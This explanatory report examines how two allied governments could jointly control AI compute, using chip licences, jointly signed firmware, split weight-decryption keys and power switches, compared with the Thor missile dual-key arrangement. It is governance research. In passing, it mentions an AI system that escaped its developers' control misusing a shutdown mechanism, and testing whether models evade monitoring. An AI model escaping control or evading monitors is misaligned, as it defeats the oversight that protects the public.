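The manufacturer's power over firmware is a problem for any joint lock. Suppose the United States and Britain agreed that a chip needed licences from both of them. The US government could in principle order an American chipmaker to sign new firmware that ignored the British licence, and Britain would lose its veto even if its signing key remained secure.

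The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposed a separate processor for checking the rules, with firmware that several parties would have to sign. Petrie, Aarne and two co-authors developed the idea in a three-part study. In their design, the AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", and everything going in or out of the chip must pass through that processor. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys inside and can disable the chip permanently. The processor could also certify, for example, that a model used less than the permitted amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. This might help with the secrecy problem that Sastry and colleagues raised.

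In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a scheme in which each government on a short list would hold a signing key, and the processor would accept new rules only if all of them had signed. Each set of rules would expire after, for example, three months, so that nobody could keep using an old version. If one government refused to sign a change, the existing rules would stay in force until they expired. The chips would then stop working or fall back on a stricter basic set of rules.

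Aarne and Petrie recognize that this would let one government shut down everyone's chips by refusing to agree to anything. They propose letting a majority extend the current rules. With two governments, a majority means both, so either could still shut down the chips by refusing to sign. If an extension needed only one signature, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that signing devices could number every signature to expose this, but they leave the details to further research.

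They also propose a design for two sides that distrust each other's engineers. Each side would build its own security processor, everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden weakness in one processor would not be enough to bypass the other. This resembles Thor, where each government's key controlled a different part of the weapon. Both sides would still need to trust the enclosure around the two processors, or put one side's enclosure inside the other's.

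### Splitting the key to a model

Two governments could control a finished model instead of the chips. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and nobody can run it without them. If the developer stores the weights only in encrypted form, whoever controls the decryption key can decide who runs the model.

Splitting such a key is mathematically easy. If the key is a number K, a computer picks a random number A of the same length and calculates B = K − A, with the result wrapping round as hours do on a clock. One government keeps A and the other keeps B. Neither government can learn anything about K from its own number, but adding the two numbers recovers K. The chip would have to do the addition inside a protected area and erase K afterwards, because anyone who saw the whole key could copy it and use it without the governments' approval.

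If one government withheld its half of the key, nobody could load the model again. A copy that was already running would continue until someone shut it down, unless the chips also needed a licence to run. Withholding the half would not stop the developer from training a different model, so a split key controls the use of AI better than its development.

Part of the technology is already on sale. Confidential computing uses hardware encryption to protect data and lets users verify some facts about a chip's configuration. Petrie and colleagues reported in April 2025 that the versions for AI chips could not yet handle work spread over several chips, which frontier models usually require. Nvidia, the American company that designs many of these chips, had suggested that its next generation would be able to.

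They propose encrypting weights so that only particular devices can decrypt them, but not splitting the key between two governments. In one use they have in mind, a country could give an ally private access to its model, on devices the ally controls, without being able to revoke that access later, which is almost the opposite of a veto.

### Cutting the power

Petrie calls direct physical control of data centres "the most straightforward governance method". For two governments, the simplest form would be two switches, one after the other on the same power line, with each government controlling one. Electricity would flow only if both switches were closed, so either government could cut it off by opening its own.

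A power switch would work with any chip and would stop a job at once. But it would also cut power to everything else on the same line, which might include hospital records or a bank's payments, so a government might hesitate to use it. The host country could probably defeat the switch. Its police would guard the building, and its electricians could bypass the other government's switch with a cable, just as an RAF crew could have overpowered the one American at a Thor site. The other government would need its own staff there to notice, and they might be able to do little more than report it.

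The table compares the four locks. The descriptions of the last two as joint arrangements are inferences from how the equipment works.

| Lock | What each government holds | What one refusal does | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licence | A signing key, or a share of one | Work stops when the current licence runs out | Proposal, perhaps possible on existing chips through firmware |
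| Jointly signed rules | A signing key | The old rules stay until they expire | Chips with signed firmware exist, but the maker signs it; the joint version is a proposal |
| Split model key | Half of the decryption key | Nobody can load the model again | Confidential computing is on sale; the split between governments is only an idea |
| Power supply | One of two switches | Everything on the line stops at once | Ordinary equipment; the joint arrangement is only an idea |

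### The arithmetic of two approvals

Under two-of-two authorization, work goes ahead only if both governments approve it. The probabilities below are illustrative and are not estimates of any real government's behavior.

Suppose a developer asks to do something dangerous, and each government has a 0.1 chance of wrongly approving it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both wrongly approve it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Requiring the second approval cuts the risk to a tenth of the risk with one government.

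Now suppose the work is safe and needed, and each government has a 0.1 chance of wrongly refusing or being out of reach. Both must approve, so the chance that the work is blocked is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19, almost twice what it would be with one government. Sastry and colleagues similarly warned that giving many parties a veto can block desirable progress, including progress towards the aims the veto was meant to serve.

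Allies are unlikely to make independent mistakes. The two governments might read the same intelligence, rely on the same company's safety tests, or consult the same few experts. The smaller ally might also approve something it doubted because it worried about annoying the larger one. Caccia's advice during the Cuban crisis reflected the same worry.

The correlation r measures how strongly the two governments' mistakes are linked, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if the governments always err together. If each errs with probability p, the chance that both err is p² + r × p × (1 − p). With p = 0.1, that is 0.01 + 0.09r. The table uses the same correlation for wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

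| Correlation | Both wrongly approve | Needed work blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.172 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.2 between the two governments' errors nearly triples the chance of a joint wrong approval, compared with independent errors. A correlation of 0.5 raises it more than fivefold. If the governments always make the same mistakes, the second key adds no safety, though it also blocks no extra work.

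The value of a second key depends on how many requests are dangerous and how much harm they would do. Suppose 90 of 100 requests are safe and 10 are dangerous. A government that misjudges 10% of each kind would on average let through 1 dangerous request and block 9 safe ones. If two such governments judged independently and both had to approve, they would let through 0.1 and block 17.1. The second key therefore prevents 0.9 dangerous runs but blocks 8.1 more safe ones, so it is worth having if a dangerous run does more than nine times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A catastrophe would easily exceed that threshold, but a somewhat unreliable chatbot might not.

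Correlation between the two governments' mistakes reduces the second key's protection and its obstruction in the same proportion, so the factor of nine does not change. Two close allies might therefore get less of both from a joint lock than they expect. They could make their mistakes more independent by using different evaluators and by each deciding before learning the other's decision.

### Starting work and stopping it

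Two governments could jointly control AI compute with a lock that stays closed until both approve, or with a switch that lets either stop work already under way. The two behave the same when both governments are paying attention and the messages get through. If one government is silent, the lock keeps work from starting, but the switch lets work continue unless the other government stops it.

With the closed lock, the work cannot start if either government stays silent, just as a Thor missile could not have been launched. The stop switch lets the work continue unless a government intervenes, so a government that noticed a danger too late, or could not get a message through, would lose its chance to stop the work in time.

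A stop switch is also easier to defeat. Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner of a chip controls what information reaches it and can block a signal to stop. They argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off switch, because the owner gains nothing by cutting the connection.

| Situation | Closed until both approve | Runs until either side stops it | Licence that both must renew |
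|---|---|---|---|
| One government objects after the work has started | The work continues | The work stops if the signal arrives | The work stops when the licence expires |
| One government is out of contact | Nothing new starts | The work continues | The work stops when the licence expires |
| The owner blocks all messages | Approved work continues | The work continues | The work stops when the licence expires |

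The renewable licence looks best in this table, but it gives both governments many more chances to block work by accident. A twelve-week training run might need a new licence from each government every week. If, for illustration, each government independently missed one renewal in a hundred, there would be a 21 per cent chance of at least one interruption. Four-week licences would reduce this to about 6 per cent, but a government that saw a danger might then have to wait up to four weeks for the work to stop. A developer that saves its progress regularly can resume an interrupted run from the last saved point.

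The governments could combine the methods by requiring both signatures to start a run, using licences lasting about a week to keep it going, and putting an emergency switch on the power supply. The switch would need strict protection. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even an AI system that had escaped its developers' control, might use a remote shutdown mechanism to disable computers that people depend on.

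Some proposals would use the power to stop as a bargaining tool. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which each bloc of countries could disable much of the other's AI compute by withholding licences. This veto would give a country that had fallen behind in AI some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, though they do not expect anyone to use it often. Two allies might find such a threat harder to tolerate than a joint decision about each large run.

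### The hardware at the end of 2026

No government has a second key of this kind yet. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia has a commercial reason to say so, because foreign customers may not want a chip that the US government can turn off, but kill switches and backdoors are also a real security concern.

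Existing controls mostly restrict who may buy chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts sales to outside companies' data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Under this rule, one government decides whether a buyer may acquire a chip, which then needs no further licence to run.

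Congress may soon add a way to track chips after they are sold. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Chip Security Act would probably go into the Senate's annual defence bill. The two houses were still negotiating in mid-November, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December. The version a House committee passed in March would give the government up to a year to require a means of detecting whether an exported chip had been illegally diverted. Companies might comply through inspections or signals that show roughly where a chip is.

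Supporters and critics disagree about whether the Chip Security Act could lead to an off switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that it does not require mechanisms such as a kill switch. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the bill would have the Commerce Department assess whether further mechanisms, which might include a kill switch, are needed. Both can be right, since a bill can order a study of a kill switch without requiring one. In either case, the bill would not create joint control, because it gives no foreign government a key.

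Tracking itself seems feasible. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, also found that location checks could work at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", though with significant shortcomings. Such checks would help two governments know which chips their agreement covered, but would not restrict what the owners ran on them.

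*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to hardware controls is adoption, not technical feasibility. That may be true of tracking and simple firmware licences. It is less convincing for a lock that must resist one of the governments that agreed to it, since that government would have expert engineers, plenty of money and often the chips themselves. Petrie and Aarne's designs still need work on tamper-proof enclosures and reliable ways to check what a chip is doing.

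A lock built into the chip would also take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started at the end of 2026, the older chips would have dropped out between about September 2030 and late 2034. The estimate assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing at its recent pace. Slower growth would mean a longer wait.

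Two governments that wanted a joint lock sooner would have to add it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the part that connects each chip to the network with one that also checks the rules. Outside companies might be able to do this without the chipmaker. The new part would be easier to remove than a circuit inside the chip, so the governments would also need seals, cameras and inspectors in the data centre.

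## Where the Thor comparison holds for AI compute and where it fails

Even if engineers built a joint lock for AI compute, each government would need to know whether its key gave it a real veto. Thor is a good guide to how allies behave when they share something dangerous and are in a hurry, but a poor one where the outcome depended on the missile itself.

### Speed weakens custody

A joint lock on AI compute would face the same pressure for speed that weakened American custody of Thor's warheads in 1960. Keeping the warheads in store would have delayed a launch by a day or more, so the two governments fitted them to the missiles. With compute, delay costs money. For example, a $10 billion cluster with a useful life of four years would lose nearly $7 million of its value each day it stood idle.

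The data centre's owner would want longer licences and automatic renewals, and might then ask to keep a copy of the foreign government's signing key on site in case the network failed. That would be like fitting the warhead to a Thor missile, because work could then start without the foreign government doing anything.

Company lobbying has reportedly already loosened a weaker control. In June 2026 President Trump issued an order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for 30 days of safety testing before release. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

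The two governments would have better reasons to resist pressure than they had with Thor. Soviet bombs could have destroyed a missile on the ground if it was slow to launch, whereas a developer that waits a week loses only money and perhaps some of its lead over a competitor. The governments might still give way if they thought China was catching up.

### A veto over one cluster

A British refusal in October 1962 would have stopped 60 missiles and left the United States with thousands of other warheads. A British key to one AI cluster would be just as limited. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a shared project in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would build very large clusters together and train frontier models on them. The plan begins with a pilot and brings in the remaining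 projects only in its fourth phase. Until then, if Britain refused to approve a training run on the joint cluster, an American company could carry out the same run on its own.

This is somewhat worse than Britain's position under the Murphy–Dean agreement. The United States could move its bombers out of Britain if the prime minister refused, but it needed another base and several hours to fly there. A developer can copy its code and data to another data centre and start again if it has enough free chips there. A lock in every new chip would prevent this among the allies, but not in China, which Belfield notes has spent decades trying to build its own chip supply chain.

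### Whose soil, whose lock

Britain's veto over Thor was harder to bypass than the American one because Britain hosted the missiles, although the United States partly offset this by owning the warheads. A joint AI cluster would more likely be in the United States. Belfield suggests putting the clusters there, with American national security agencies running their physical, cyber and personnel security. The United States would then be both the host and the main supplier. A British official at the site would be as isolated as the American authentication officer was in Britain, and Britain would own nothing equivalent to the warhead.

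The table extends the comparison to a cluster in Britain. Its last column is a judgement.

| Arrangement | What the host has | What the supplier has | Stronger lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor in Britain | British crews and police at every site | American warheads and spare parts | Britain's |
| Joint cluster in the United States | American guards, power supply and courts | Mostly American chip designs and firmware | America's, by a wide margin |
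| Joint cluster in Britain | British guards, power supply and courts | Mostly American chip designs and firmware | Britain's for cutting the power, America's for disabling the chips |

If Britain kept its signing key for an American data centre in London, nobody at the site could force an official to hand it over, as an RAF crew might have done with the authentication officer. An American government that wanted to get past the British lock would have to attack the chips instead. It would have the chips, the building and probably the help of the chips' designer, so the lock would depend on how well the hardware resisted tampering.

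Some allies are also suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and TSMC manufactures the chips in Taiwan. Belfield argues that this gives allies leverage over the United States. That leverage would work slowly, much as American control of Thor's spare parts would have, because a Dutch refusal would limit future chips but leave installed ones running. Britain has less leverage of this kind. Belfield expects it to contribute mainly AI talent and a close intelligence relationship.

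### Computing has no moment of launch

Everyone at a Thor site would have known if a missile had been launched. It is harder to tell when AI chips are put to a different use, because they run all the time and the same chips may serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log all its work by the hours of chip time it uses. The log would separate research from serving customers, internal use and safety monitoring. In their example, a company spends 66 per cent of its compute on research to make its models more capable, and an agreement to slow down would cut this to 20 per cent. Two governments that adopted such a scheme would authorize a share of the work over several months. A refusal could be partial, and the governments might disagree about whether the company had obeyed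 it.

They would also have to define the work they wanted to restrict. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for a definition. Restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, companies should not be able to escape it by relabelling what they do, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would pass all three tests, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition. It would let companies use their remaining compute for safety research and give outsiders access, which spreads power and information. They accept that the boundary will be fuzzy and would rather restrict some harmless work than miss something important.

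Bomber Command could raise the Thor missiles' readiness without a joint decision. An AI developer could do much more without one, because a rule about large training runs would leave it free to do thousands of smaller experiments first.

An advantage of AI training being continuous is that the governments could stop it partway, whereas a launched Thor could not be recalled. A developer can pause a training run, let evaluators test the partly trained model and then resume. Two governments could therefore approve a run a month at a time, using the test results to inform each decision, instead of agreeing on everything at the start.

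### Copies of the weights

American custodians could count Thor's warheads, so they could tell if one was missing. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the two governments might not know about the theft. Locking the cluster that trained the model would not give them control over a copy running on other chips.

Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, though he thinks export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain. A joint agreement would therefore need a rule on publishing weights, which the Thor agreement never needed.

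Theft is harder to rule out. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organization, on which only the top two levels protect against determined states. When he wrote in September 2024, no AI company had reached the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. He thinks going further would require government help, intrusive staff vetting and windowless rooms.

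Adding an ally also adds people who could leak. Belfield takes this worry seriously and cites Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the wartime atomic bomb project. A split decryption key would help, but the model has to be decrypted somewhere while it runs, and an insider could try to copy it there.

### Better algorithms need fewer chips

A Thor needed its warhead as much in 1963 as in 1959, but the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls as researchers find better methods. A lock that applies only above a certain amount of compute therefore gradually covers a smaller share of the models with that ability.

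*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed how the Claude models, made by the American company Anthropic, had improved during the main stage of their training. Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He credited rapid progress in algorithms.

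In 2024, Belfield described 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and regulators meant the threshold to rise over time so that it covered only a few frontier models. Two years later, most of Anthropic's new models were below it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The site also reported that Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ since June 2026. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ on its own could miss some quite capable models.

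Given these numbers, small monitoring errors are also more serious. Dean and Larsen think strict auditing could keep the error in a company's compute records to about 6 per cent, even if the company tried to cheat. If that meant 6 per cent of all the work on a cluster running at 10²⁰ calculations a second, the error would be about 1.9 × 10²⁶ calculations a year, more than most of the 2026 Claude models needed.

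On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covered most of the year's models, not necessarily the strongest. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods that became available in 2026 might cut this to a third. By that estimate, a developer would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it.

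Nesov is right that compute still matters, but a gain of that size every year would soon be a problem for a joint lock. The table starts from his guess of 3 × 10²⁶ and assumes, for illustration, that the compute needed to match the same model falls by two-thirds each year.

| Years from now | Operations needed to match the model | Would a lock set at 10²⁵ apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
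| 1 | 1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 2 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Only just |
| 4 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | No |

Even if older chips were replaced in 3.7 years, Petrie and Aarne's fastest schedule, a built-in lock would arrive too late to control models as capable as those of 2026. It could still apply to the largest runs of the 2030s, which would presumably produce much stronger models. Belfield had already conceded that significant algorithmic improvements would make his proposals "much less motivating".

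The governments could base their decisions on what a model can do instead of how much computing it used. Kaplan prefers something like this. He would test a finished model's abilities and whether it can evade monitoring, measure how much AI contributes to building new systems, and give outside evaluators access to the companies' internal work. But by the time a finished model can be tested, its weights already exist and someone could steal them. Compute is a cruder measure, but it is available before the training run starts, so the governments would probably need both.

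### Smaller findings from the Thor sites

The remaining findings are mostly about people and procedures. The right-hand column is again a judgement.

| Finding from Thor | Does it hold for AI compute? |
|---|---|
| Leaders might have had no time to consult | Mostly not, because training takes weeks. An emergency shutdown could be just as rushed. |
| The RAF could not launch alone in 1959 because it lacked training and data | Yes. The developer's staff would understand the model far better than officials of either government. |
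| A fault in the American keyway could arm a missile | Yes, and it could be worse. If all the chips ran the same software, one flaw might open every lock at once. |
| Two officers who trusted each other could have ignored their orders | Less so. The officials who approve work could be in different countries and need never meet. |
| Each officer checked only his own side's order | It need not. A chip can check both signatures against the same request. |

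### The models that Washington withdrew in June 2026

The two governments never disagreed over launching a Thor, so nobody found out how a refusal would have worked. In June 2026 the United States and its allies disagreed over access to AI models, but no joint lock existed.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and Fable had stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. It believed that someone had shown the government a way round Fable's safeguards, and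 it considered the bypass minor.

Washington may have wanted that result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government was trying to stop Americans from using the models too, and chose export controls because it had the power to impose them. Officials had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, but the company did not.

Allies received no special treatment. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but British users lost access along with everyone else. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Downing Street spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption, and that a source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that officials expected any relaxation to apply worldwide.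 Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, and the EU lost it within days.

The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let Anthropic give Mythos to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the order four days later, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on 1 July that users around the world had Fable again.

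A British key would not have prevented any of the first two weeks, because a second key can only keep a model switched off. Washington did not need a key, because it could stop both models by sending a letter to a company subject to American law. A joint lock on American soil would therefore add little to American power and would mainly give the ally a veto.

The key might have been useful on 26 June, when Britain could have refused to let Mythos run for American companies until British ones had access too. It might also have given Britain a say in secret uses of the model. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. But the American government would not grant Britain an exemption, so it probably would not have let Britain hold up its intelligence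 work.

As worded, the order would also have shut out British officials sent to inspect a model before authorizing it, because they would have been foreign nationals. In the 1950s, American law let Britain have the rocket but not the warhead. Export controls could divide a joint AI project in a similar way unless Congress wrote an exception for it.

Allied users needed a dependable supply more than they needed a veto. Robert McNamara gave Britain thirty months' notice before ending support for Thor, while Anthropic's customers got no notice of the block. Key (2026) warned in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that if such blocks became frequent, British companies building on American models would always be a step behind. The administration was meanwhile promoting packages of American AI to its allies, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export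 controls* (2026).

The Commerce Department can withdraw access again. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes an executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, who said governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Allies also don't know the current rules. The administration finished its framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, and according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), outsiders cannot tell whether it bars sharing models with foreign governments. British MPs did not know the Murphy–Dean procedures either, but they at least had a published agreement that promised a joint decision.

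### The case for allied joint control

The best argument for sharing control is that it makes a very powerful technology harder for one government to misuse. Belfield compares a project run by private companies, one run by a single government, and one led by the United States with its allies. He ranks the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race with rivals, and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility.

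Belfield reasons that allies would want to see and discuss evidence before a risky step, so one leader would find it harder to act alone. The Manhattan Project had no such check. Its leaders hid much of its funding from Congress and the Cabinet, and the public never debated whether to build or use the atomic bomb. He also thinks a joint project would frighten adversaries less, because a president could hardly persuade several allies to join a surprise attack without word getting out. An adversary that felt safer would have less reason to threaten an attack of its own.

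Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes a domestic version of the argument, that no president should have sole power over the release of frontier models. He writes that an administration with secret rules could give the newest models to one party's national committee before an election and refuse them to the other's. He wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and perhaps to create a power to override the president.

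Congress and the courts would be a better check than an ally on abuses of that kind. They have legal authority over the president, and Britain would be very reluctant to withhold its key over an American election. An ally's key would be more useful against misuse aimed at other countries, where the ally may have interests of its own and American courts may have little power to intervene.

### The case against it

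The risk of paralysis is serious enough that Belfield does not propose a second key for the allied project. He considers requiring unanimous or majority agreement among members, and concludes that such rules could produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. He expects the United States to make the main decisions and to notify or consult the other members, who could complain or leave but would have no explicit right to decide.

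That is less than Britain got for Thor. It also weakens Belfield's case on misuse, which depends on allies being able to restrain the United States. An ally's threat to leave would be strong while the project still needed allied money and chips, but weaker once a finished cluster was running in the United States, because the ally would have to leave the cluster behind.

Governments can also bargain with a key. Britain might withhold approval of a safe training run to get a better trade deal, and the United States could put much greater pressure on an ally to approve a dangerous one. Belfield doubts that allies could build a rival project if Washington excluded them, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China. A government that relies on such protection might approve work it thought unsafe. Axios describes the Trump administration's approach to alliances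 as transactional, which would make such pressure more likely.

A joint lock could also make people feel safer than they were. Ministers could truthfully tell Parliament that no run on the joint cluster could begin without British consent, while developers trained similar models on other clusters or with fewer chips. Sandys's promise of a "joint positive decision" on Thor was also true, but it applied only to those missiles. Chatham House makes a related criticism of the June order, arguing that blocking models just before release does nothing to slow the development of stronger ones.

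Two close allies could probably tolerate the risk of paralysis, since they could agree in advance on deadlines and on who breaks a deadlock. It would be harder to stop either of them from using its key as leverage. The false sense of safety is the most serious objection, because each improvement in algorithms would leave more dangerous work outside joint control while the public assurance stayed the same.
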